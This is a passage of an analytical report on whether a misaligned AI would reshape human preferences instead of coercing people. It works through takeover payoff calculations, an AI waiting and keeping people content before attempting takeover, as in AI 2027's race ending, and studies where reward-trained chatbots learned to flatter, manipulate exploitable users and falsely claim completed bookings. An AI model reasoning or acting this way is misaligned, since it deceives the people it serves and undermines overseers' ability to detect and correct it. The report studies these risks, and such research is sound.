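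Suppose, for illustration, that spreading its values now is worth 5 to the AI, a successful takeover is worth 100, and a failed one is worth −20. If the AI would have a 90 per cent chance of taking over after waiting long enough, an attempt would then be worth 88. Waiting is better only if the AI has at least about a 6 per cent chance of getting that far with its goals intact. A model that its makers will replace next year might not have that chance, unless it expects its successors to share its goals.

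Promoting strange values openly also makes it harder for an AI to lie in wait, since people would learn what it wants and could retrain it. Grace concluded that AIs which spread their values would be much more visible than AIs which lie in wait, so we should perhaps expect less scheming. That seems right for an AI that argues for its values openly, but not for one that quietly takes them for granted in a billion conversations, a method she also lists.

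Grace limited her claim to superficial values, the things people happen to want in a particular time and place, such as opera or quiet flats. People who have come to like striped flags would still object to losing control of their power stations. So her argument supports shaping mainly where the new wants directly produce something the AI values, and it is much less informative about whether shaping could remove resistance. One commenter on the post argued that a taste for stripes leaves room for everything else in life, but that an AI that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes would be a serious problem. Such an AI would have to change people much more deeply, and they would have much more reason to stop it.

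### What an AI would weigh before trying to take over

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed five factors that decide whether an AI with long-term goals would rationally attempt a takeover rather than choose an alternative. In a later essay, he illustrated a slightly revised version of the list with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system.

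If she leaves the system alone, she keeps her job, and the value of her best benign alternative is how much she likes that job. If the theft works, she gets about $10 million but has to live abroad under a false name. Her ambition is how much she wants the money on those terms. Her inhibition is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take to get it. She might also go to prison, and her aversion to failure is how much she wants to avoid that. The last factor is her chance of success, which she puts at about half.

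An AI's best benign alternative is its favourite plan that doesn't involve takeover. Carlsmith noted that the same analysis covers milder ways of seeking power, including manipulating people. An AI would therefore have reason to shape people's preferences only if doing so were better for it than both trying to take over and honestly doing its job. An AI that gets most of what it wants from ordinary work would have little reason to attempt takeover or shape preferences.

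The numbers above can stand in for the first comparison. If p is the chance that a takeover succeeds, an attempt is worth 100p − 20(1 − p). Shaping is worth 5 in expectation, after allowing for the chance that it fails or that people discover it. The takeover is the better choice when

100p − 20(1 − p) > 5

which means when p is more than 25/120, or about 21 per cent. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of taking over should shape people instead, and an AI with a one-in-three chance should not. The threshold moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

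| Change to the example | Takeover is better once its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 21% |
| Failure costs the AI nothing | 5% |
| Failure is worth −100, because the makers would delete every copy | 53% |
| Success is worth 60, because fighting damages what the AI wanted | 31% |
| Shaping is worth 40 | 50% |

The fourth row reflects Carlsmith's point that someone might want a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but will get only a wasteland if they have to bomb it flat to take it. An AI that needs skilled people and working factories would face this problem whenever it used much force, while shaping what people want would leave both intact.

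Training a system against force alone could also make changing people's preferences relatively more attractive to it. Carlsmith described a worry known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which a capable system finds a plan that achieves much the same result without breaking the letter of its constraints. For example, a system successfully trained to avoid violence and outright lies might still change what people want through years of friendly and truthful conversation, without doing anything it recognises as violence or lying.

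Carlsmith's main conclusion was that the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on takeover being very easy, by many different routes. Then the AI need not worry about failing, it can choose a route it has no inhibitions against, and even a slight preference for being in charge is enough to motivate it. In the example, p would be close to 1, and shaping what people want would have to be worth almost 100 to match takeover. If takeover is risky or there are few ways to do it, all five factors matter again.

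A more pessimistic commenter on Carlsmith's post guessed that even an AI too weak to be sure of winning would value its best benign alternative at close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. Honest work would then be worth almost nothing to the AI, which would remove one obstacle to shaping. But shaping would be no more attractive relative to takeover, because the 5 in the example comes from successful influence, not from honest work.

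### Paying people for what the AI needs

An AI might get what it needs without fighting people or changing what they want. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that violent takeover has downsides for AIs, which give them a reason to compromise. On his view, a misaligned AI could take a job and spend its wages on whatever it wanted, even if that was only paperclips. An extremely capable AI would earn extremely high wages, so it would have little to gain from stealing.

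Barnett also pointed out that people don't closely share one another's values, yet most never try to overpower the rest. Societies rarely seize retired people's savings, though the retired could hardly defend themselves. He thought AIs might respect human property for a similar reason. Each generation of AI will eventually become obsolete, so it would not want to set a precedent for the strong to take property from the obsolete.

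This is what this report calls payment, and it has a clear advantage over shaping. An AI that needs ten thousand engineers to keep its power stations running can offer them wages tomorrow. It doesn't have to work out how to make them want the work for its own sake, or worry that they will go back to their old desires, because they wanted money all along.

The weakness is that people need to have something worth buying. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares humanity's hope of trading for sunlight to a plan to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. He might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, but he will not pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

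Under the standard economic principle of comparative advantage, a country gains from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. But this assumes that each country keeps its own land and resources. If a powerful AI could produce more by taking over the farmland that feeds its human workers, the gains from employing them would not stop it.

The usual short reply to people who hope for trade with AI is that humans don't bargain with ants because ants have nothing we couldn't simply take. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, called that explanation broadly wrong. The comparison is certainly poor in one respect, because an AI could make an agreement with people, whereas nobody can make one with an ant. Barnett's case depends on a separate question, which is how long people would continue to have something to offer.

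### Why shifting power undermines a bargain

An AI may be unable to get some of what it needs through trade, whatever it offers in return. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explained why, using a model that political scientists developed for wars between states. Two sides divide a pot of resources. If they fight, part of the pot is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

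Goldstein argued that such bargains could easily fail between people and AIs. The two sides might disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind. Many people might assume that an AI would always be a docile servant, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. This also makes coercion difficult, since a threat does not work on people who are sure they would win.

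Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, those odds can change. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on. The resources yield one unit a year for ten years, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 units.

If they make peace, the AI can demand at least 0.64 of each later year's unit, because it could expect that much from fighting. People would then get at most 0.36 a year. Even if the AI let them have all of the first year's unit, they would end up with at most 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 units. They can expect more from fighting now, so they should fight. The AI can expect only 2.4 units from a war this year. Both sides would therefore prefer a lasting deal that gave people seven units and the AI three, but nothing would hold the AI to it after the first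 year.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Goldstein gave the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining power later. He expected the problem to be severe with AI because its capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. Agreeing to an off-switch would weaken the AI, and allowing it to improve itself would weaken people's position. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would give the AI slightly more power to use in the next round of bargaining.

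So a misaligned AI may be able to buy people's labour but not their ability to switch it off. The engineers can sell a day's work and still refuse to work tomorrow, but if people sell the off-switch, they lose what they would need to make the AI pay.

Goldstein's analysis applies to AI with roughly human-level power. He set aside far stronger systems because they wouldn't think strategically about humans, just as humans don't think strategically about the ants they step on.

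### Whether shaping avoids the problem

Preference-shaping seems to avoid the commitment problem because it does not rely on anyone's promise. In the ten-year example, people compare 5.6 units with 4.24 because they want the units for themselves. If they wanted the AI to have the units instead, they would have no reason to attack before it grew stronger, and the AI would not have to worry that they might later break an agreement to leave it running. This is probably the best reason for a middling AI to prefer shaping to an openly negotiated deal.

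But the commitment problem disappears only once the shaping has worked. Until then, people still have their old wants, and changing those wants gives the AI more power over them, as improving itself would. If people noticed, they would have the usual reason for a preventive attack, and perhaps a stronger one, since they would stand to lose their wish to object as well as their ability to win. Shaping therefore avoids the problem only if people don't notice the shaping or don't mind it.

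The AI would also have to change what people want among everyone who could attack it. If it had won over the citizens of one country, the government of another would see a growing power with a devoted population, and might think it more urgent than before to go to war early.

Shaping what people want also gives them no assurance about what the AI will do later. They stop asking for assurance, which suits the AI, but it could still turn on them once it was strong enough.

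### An AI with no use for people

All of this assumes premise 5, that the AI's goals require living people whose compliance matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that premise for any sufficiently capable AI. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient means to an end, so a superintelligence would keep them around only if it cared specifically about people flourishing. It also argues that an AI with drives that look humane, such as a sort of curiosity, could satisfy them in stranger ways that involve no people.

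Many people hope that an AI would care about humanity a little and spare it a small share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on this one. People who want to conserve nature might still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise edit them to suit its taste. Or it might let humanity grow and change, but steer that growth to fit its own odd preferences. They meant these as illustrations of how caring can go wrong, not as predictions, since they expect that no AI will come even this close to caring about people.

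These cases don't fit neatly into the simple contrast between shaping people and discarding them. The AI would change what people want because it preferred them that way, not to save itself the trouble of guarding them, since it could already do as it liked. The efficiency argument that began with Huxley doesn't apply here, but people could still end up contented.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, premise 5 fails for the most powerful systems. But their argument concerns an AI that can already reshape the world. An AI would first have to acquire that ability, and if it needed people's work or permission in the meantime, it would have a temporary reason to keep them content.

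### Contentment as a stage on the way to takeover

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such a period. An American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against it. In the version called the race ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, for fear of losing a race with China. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. This avoids the difficulty with waiting described earlier, because replacing Agent-4 no longer replaces its goals.

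By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly carry out a coup, but people could still probably shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics. It adjusts its advice, arranges favours between politicians, and does something plainly criminal, such as blackmail, only when it is almost certain that nobody will find out. It loses very little by waiting a few years, because it plans to colonise space and nearly everything it wants lies in the distant future.

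In 2028, people lose their jobs, but Agent-5 helps governments manage the change so well that workers are happy to be replaced. Even suspicious people often mellow after long conversations with it. By 2029, apart from a few niche industries, people either go through the motions of their old jobs or relax on a luxurious basic income. Most of those who are still frightened or unhappy choose astonishing entertainment over posting angry messages online. Meanwhile, robot factories are spreading. The robot economy depends heavily on human suppliers at first, but less as it grows.

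By this time a joint American and Chinese successor, Consensus-1, has replaced Agent-5, and everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity. Consensus-1 still waits, because this makes success more certain. In 2030, it gets permission to build in areas where people live. When the remaining people become too much of an obstacle, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Very little of this is preference-shaping. People already like prosperity and entertainment before Agent-5 arrives, and it supplies both. In a note on persuasion, AI 2027 explains that it deliberately does not claim a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. So in the race ending, Agent-5 mainly gives people things they already want and persuades them, which an AI could do without knowing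 how to give people new wants.

Premise 4 hardly matters in the story either. People's contentment needs to last from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030, about two and a half years. Shaping that takes a lot of resources up front would not break even in that time, according to the calculation in the previous section. An AI that expects to do without people soon has good reason to choose whatever keeps them quiet for now with the fewest resources.

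Under the invented numbers, an AI might not keep people content permanently. Suppose that an immediate takeover attempt has a 15 per cent chance of success and is therefore worth −2, less than the 5 from shaping people permanently. But suppose that a few years of contentment would raise the chance of success to 90 per cent if nobody discovered the plan, making the attempt worth 88. Even with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, which would be worth −20 to the AI, waiting and then attempting a takeover would be worth 0.5 × 88 − 0.5 × 20 = 34. An AI that can use people's contentment to prepare a takeover would keep them content permanently only if takeover offered it little extra or stayed out of reach.

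The race ending is a good forecast only if its assumptions about persuasion, robots and secrecy are right. One dispute is whether people could use their own AI tools to resist the persuasion. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a participant predicted that anyone who tried to write a version of the story where people do this would have trouble explaining how they got the tools built. This is a fair challenge, but the fact that a story is hard to write is weak evidence about what people could do.

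### Conditions that favour or defeat shaping

Whether shaping is the AI's best choice depends on its circumstances more than on any general superiority of contentment over fear. Six conditions matter most:

| Condition | Why it favours shaping | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs people's labour or consent | Willing people keep supplying both, and don't sell their consent and then regret it | Machines can do the work, or nobody can withhold consent any longer |
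| The AI has a long horizon | A large initial effort has time to repay itself | The AI needs people for only a few years, so it can pay or threaten them |
| The AI has weak means of force | Takeover and threats would probably fail | Takeover becomes likely to succeed, or automated enforcement becomes cheap |
| The AI has rivals | People devoted to it are allies that a rival cannot easily buy | Rivals reshape the same people, or make a deal with the AI at people's expense |
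| People are unlikely to detect the shaping | They have no occasion for a preventive attack | Researchers or rival systems expose it while the old wants are still strong |
| The AI's goals refer to human approval | Approving people are part of what it wants | It can get approval from some other source |

Some of these conditions conflict. A patient AI has enough time for changing what people want to be worth the effort, but it also has enough time to build the machines that would end its need for people. An AI that depends on millions of people has the most to gain by changing them, yet the more people it tries to change, the more likely someone is to notice. Rivals make loyal people more valuable but also harder to keep loyal. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs deal with their rivalry by reaching an agreement, and people's loyalty to either side makes no difference.

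The case in which a misaligned AI would gain most from changing what people want is therefore fairly narrow. The AI would talk to a great many people, rely on them for electricity and repairs, have little prospect of replacing them for decades, and know how to change their wants without alarming them. If it met all these conditions except the last, it would probably do better to pay people, since payment works through wants they already have.

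Goals that refer to human approval are different because they could give an AI a reason to keep contented people around even after it had a decisive advantage. Such goals might not protect the people alive now. In AI 2027's race ending, the AI has killed humanity and bred human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in something like offices all day, look at reports of what the AI is doing, and excitedly approve of everything. An AI that wanted approval could also come to shape people without planning to, if its developers had rewarded it for getting approval.

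## How wants can be reshaped without a plan to do so

Developers train chatbots partly by reward. The model writes answers, people or other models score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If answers that change people score well, training will make those answers more common. The model doesn't have to compare shaping people with threatening or paying them, as a strategic AI would. Similarly, a baker who drops whatever sells badly may end up with sweeter bread without planning to, and his customers may come to like sweeter food.

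### Rewards that favour changing the person

A system has an influence incentive when it can score higher by changing the person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how to look for one by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path runs from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward. A video recommender can have this incentive because its choice of videos affects the viewer's tastes, which affect what he clicks on the next week, and his clicks are the reward.

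The strength of a system's incentive to influence people depends on how easily it can change them. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that a system whose outputs barely affect anyone will probably have no such incentive, because changing people would take too much effort to be worthwhile. A system that can influence people easily will often have one, since its reward usually depends in some way on what they do. Developers can therefore create an influence incentive without changing the reward. For example, if they train a more persuasive model on the same thumbs-up button as the old one, changing the user may increase the model's reward enough to be worthwhile for the first time.

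The same paper distinguishes incentive from intent, and it defines intent as requiring something like planning how an action will affect a goal. A system can have an incentive but never act on it because it has too little data or training. It can also act on an incentive without planning anything.

A system can influence what people want even without an incentive to do so. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a recommender designed to learn its users' tastes as if they were fixed. Their model assumes that tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends, though they did not observe this drift in people. They found that the system can polarise its users if it relies heavily on recommendations that have already worked and seldom tries others.

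### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the usual mathematical model of reward-based training, a system's action changes the state of the world, and a fixed function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring function change. They wrote θ for a person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and R_θ for the scores the person gives in that state. Each action can change both the world and θ. The same action may then be worth −100 to a person on Monday and 100 on Tuesday, and the model has no rule for which score counts.

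The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he would later become a conspiracy theorist. But a single exposure turns him into one, and he then wants to see them all the time. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his old self.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. The first exposure scores −100, because the old Bob judges it, and every later one scores 100, because the new Bob does. If doing nothing scores zero, then over H steps the system collects

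−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is positive for any H above 2. Over ten steps, it earns 800 by converting Bob and nothing by leaving him alone.

This resembles the earlier break-even calculation, in which a ruler spends a lot at the start and saves every year afterwards, but the upkeep is different. Bob relapses as soon as the system stops, so premise 4, that changed wants last, is false of him. This makes no difference, because he gives his highest scores to the exposures that keep him converted. A system that runs on approval is therefore rewarded for upkeep that a ruler would have to pay for.

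Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a person who can change once and never change back. If the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, a system that optimizes over a long enough period has an incentive to change him. This holds however much score the system loses at first, because the later gains eventually outweigh the loss.

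Making systems short-sighted would work for Bob, but it wouldn't prevent influence that benefits the system only in the short run. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user think less of later recommendations, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead won't. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

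### Eight ways to score a changing person

If adding up momentary scores gives the wrong answer, perhaps some other version of the person should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It favours converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It favours converting Bob even in a single step, because only the converted Bob gives a score |
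| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in early wants, and may still change him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping him do better than that, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but his wants must develop as they would have without the AI | It often allows little except doing nothing |
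| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later | It favours clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of him the designers consider right | The designers have to choose, and pursuing that version's wants may still change him |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies |

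A system that follows the initial reward can still change what people want. This reward looks safest because a system that ignores such changes would seem to have no reason to cause them, but Carroll and colleagues gave a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. His AI assistant, which serves his initial wants, motivates him to become one. This changes what he wants, because he finds that he hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his initial wants.

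They thought that the usual method of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, comes close to the final reward. The rater judges an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already had its effect.

All of these are toy cases with numbers chosen to make a point. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often. But the problem remained even when Carroll and colleagues gave the designer perfect knowledge of how people's wants would change, which no real developer has. They were still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants should count.

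### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

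In the first kind, a user told a therapy chatbot that he was tempted by something such as drugs or theft, and gave it a good rating if it supported him. The model learned to encourage him. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. When users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying smoking, the model left the drawbacks out of its advice. The simulation gave these users a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings. In the last kind, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

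These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters.

Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users, some gullible or overdependent, while the rest gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

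Neither of the remedies they tried worked well. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming to have made the booking and instead more often talked the user out of wanting one.

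The booking result comes closest to preference-shaping. In the therapy and political conversations, the model mostly encouraged wants and opinions that the users already had. In the booking task, it could not give the user what she wanted, so it could get a good rating only by getting her to want something else, especially once the filter had ruled out lying. Carlsmith's worry about the nearest unblocked neighbour, a plan that gets round the letter of a constraint, also applies to training, which can produce such a workaround without the model planning it.

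It is hard to say whether the model had a plan. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes misreading the situation to do so. They called this motivated reasoning, and warned that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

The experiment used simulated users, and its designers decided which harmful answers those users would reward. They acknowledged that the set-up for undecided users was unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two turns, too short to show whether any change in users' wants would last. When the designers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. The study is good evidence that a model trained on users' ratings will learn to exploit flaws in them, but it doesn't measure how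 common such flaws are.

### Real users and competing models

Some months later, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reported the same kind of training with real users. The researchers first trained a model to predict which answers Meta AI users would mark with a heart emoji, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a modest weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a heavier weight raised it by 28 per cent.

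Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly". When the researchers weighted hearts too heavily, it began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without helping users. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. The predictor also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

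These effects are much milder than those in the simulations. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28 per cent rise from that rate would mean about 1.3 in a thousand. Han and colleagues also kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They didn't look for a minority of users who got worse advice, or measure whether users came to want anything different. They did show that a company can train on users' approval at scale, and that the chatbot's manner shifts towards what its users reward.

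In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) added competition. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members with 20 different personas chose between rival messages, and the models learned from the winners. El and Zou checked for dishonesty and other harms before and after training. Harmful behavior increased in 18 of their 20 comparisons, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

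The paper's headline figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, but the rate only went from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The other model's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, while its posts became more popular. In one sales comparison, misrepresentation rose by more than half with practically no gain in sales. Competition for an audience therefore seems to favour dishonesty fairly often, even though dishonesty doesn't always win. Like most of this research, the paper measured whether a message persuaded someone, not whether it left them with new wants.

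Much of the discussion in 2026 has extended the argument without new measurements of preference change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that has learned a user's tastes gradually shifts them towards its own objectives and then appears to serve the user's wishes. This would be preference-shaping in the full sense, but the paper presents it as a risk, not a finding.

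### Why approval favours contentment over fear

A chatbot that threatened its users would get bad ratings, and many of them would leave. Training on approval would therefore discourage threats long before the model could learn whether they worked. Encouragement, agreement and cheerfulness get good ratings straight away. Meta's heart predictor gave low scores even to refusing a request, which thwarts someone far more mildly than a threat does. A system trained this way would tend to keep people content without ever having worked out that contentment takes less effort to maintain than fear.

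None of these studies set out to measure threats, so this conclusion is mostly an inference from what people reward. The inference holds only while people can rate the system freely. A user who believed the chatbot could punish him for a bad rating might send hearts out of fear, which would be preference falsification, and training would then reinforce whatever had frightened him.

Rewarding an AI for attention may have quite different effects from rewarding it for approval. Lankireddy and colleagues mention the concern that a platform trained to maximise engagement has reason to recommend hateful posts, because people comment on them and share them more. Its users might be absorbed but furious. An agent rewarded for finishing a task may not depend on anyone's approval, in which case this argument gives it no reason to avoid coercion.

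An AI can also keep people content without changing what they want. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes how raters who reward affirmation teach a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Such a model gives users the reassurance they were already looking for. This is closer to rewarding them than to reshaping their preferences, though a person who gets unlimited reassurance for years may come to need it.

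Some people also dislike obvious flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online discussions, found that some who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Developers could respond by reducing flattery, but the raters who remain could also be those who like it. Training on ratings alone would then favour either less flattery or flattery that is harder to notice.

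### How culture could shift with nobody steering it

The discussion so far concerns one system and its users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems and institutions, each pursuing ordinary aims, could together change what people want and reduce their influence over society, even if no AI seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues treated culture as a population of beliefs, habits, stories and values that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and techniques for settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to carry them, which has limited the damage, because an idea that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues thought AI could weaken that limit. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on culture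 themselves, an idea might spread because machines reproduce it easily, whatever it does to people.

Several pressures would push people towards a culture of this sort. Companies can offer AI companions with endless patience and affection, which few people find in their friends. As more conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who avoid it miss more. AI could also test new variants of a story or slogan far faster than people learn to resist them. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media addiction, and Kulveit and colleagues expected AI to bring subtler versions of such problems before society could develop what they call cultural antibodies.

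Companies that profit from replacing workers also have reason to spend some of the profit on making the public and the government more favourable to replacement, though each company may be pursuing only next year's sales. In a more extreme economic scenario, people struggle to afford land and energy while entertainment and pleasure-giving drugs are plentiful. The market would then supply something like the soma that Huxley's Controllers gave out as a deliberate policy, but would do so because it was cheap to make.

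Kulveit and colleagues gave an early example of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example is rather weak because the harm was small, as they admitted, and Sydney became famous because human readers found it fascinating.

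*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the broader objection that this and similar accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled for a decade, people might have time to develop the resistance that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lack. People still choose most of what they read and buy, so a culture that made them miserable would lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this protection lasts only as long as people have money to spend, and they expect AI to take over the work that earns it.

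Their argument also doesn't predict contentment in particular. The ideas that spread fastest might be conspiracy theories or polarising politics, and a population gripped by them would be neither content nor compliant. They described a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes while losing its influence, and conceded that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself". The process they described doesn't require a misaligned AI either, since every system in it could be doing what its owner asked. Their argument adds to the ways people's wants might change, but it lends little support to the claim that an AI would find shaping those wants more efficient than force.

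### Limiting how far a system may shift wants

If AI systems will influence people's wants anyway, developers might at least limit how much. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical paper for a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics, proposes such a limit. It compares the wants a person would be expected to have under a given system with those expected under some baseline. It then caps both the gap at each point in time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

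Suppose a developer scores, from 0 to 100, how much a woman wants to spend her evenings with a chatbot instead of her friends. Without the chatbot she would stay at 20, and with it she moves to 23, a gap of 3. If the developer allows a gap of at most 5 in any month and a total of 60 across all months, this gap could last for twenty months. Because the monthly gaps add up, even a small permanent change eventually reaches any fixed limit on the total.

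Kanwal and Tran meant the monthly cap to limit how fast wants may change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so the woman's score could jump by 4 points in a single month without breaking the rule. The formula also compares expected wants, so if a developer applied it to the average user, a recommender that pushed half its users towards each extreme might show no gap. More careful definitions could probably fix both problems.

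They also proposed other constraints, including that the person should endorse the outcome when she looks back at the end. Successful preference-shaping easily meets this constraint. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad that the system converted him, and the citizens of *Brave New World* would mostly approve of their conditioning. The limit on total influence is therefore the proposal's most direct obstacle to contented compliance.

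That limit depends on the baseline, which is hard to choose. The person's present wants won't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that a system that holds users to their past preferences will fit them less well over time. Kanwal and Tran suggested that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor's influence in education.

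Kanwal and Tran acknowledged that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's wants are already heading somewhere harmful. For example, a gambler's craving might grow if a chatbot left him alone. A chatbot that helped him quit would move his wants far from that baseline and might break the limit, while one that ignored his gambling would stay within it. To allow the help, someone has to judge that wanting to gamble less is an improvement, and they accepted that their mathematics can't supply that judgment.

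Even with an agreed baseline, someone has to measure how far people's wants have moved from it. Nobody can observe wants directly, and in the proposal the system infers them from what people say and do. A misaligned system could underestimate its own influence, so an outside auditor would need to measure it by comparing users with non-users. If nearly everyone came to live with AI, too few non-users might remain, and the auditor could then compare one system's influence only with another's.

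## What authoritarian governments have chosen

No AI system has yet had to keep a population obedient, but many dictators have, and researchers' counts show that dictators have become less violent since the 1970s and 1980s. This only partly supports Huxley's forecast that rulers would replace force with something more efficient. Most of the less violent rulers don't try to change what their citizens want, and local governments in China arrested more people when surveillance became cheaper.

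### The decline in political killing

Guriev and Treisman, whose model of the incompetent dictator appears above, also collected data on real dictators. The data cover every leader who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five consecutive years. They used more than 950 sources, such as truth commission reports and newspapers, to estimate how many people each ruler's agents killed for political reasons up to 2015. They counted assassinations, executions, shootings of unarmed protesters and all deaths of political prisoners in custody, even those the authorities blamed on natural causes. They left out deaths in fighting between two armed sides.

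They averaged the killings over each ruler's years in office and grouped the rulers by the decade in which they took power. For political prisoners, they used the count from each ruler's worst year because complete yearly counts didn't exist.

| Share of rulers who | Earlier cohort | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| Did so, leaving out civil wars and rulers who served over 10 years | 61% (1970s) | 17% |
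| Held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| Held more than 100 | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

There are exceptions, such as Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who took power in 2000 and averaged nearly 1,500 killings a year. Still, the fall is large, and the second row shows that the decline in civil wars doesn't explain it.

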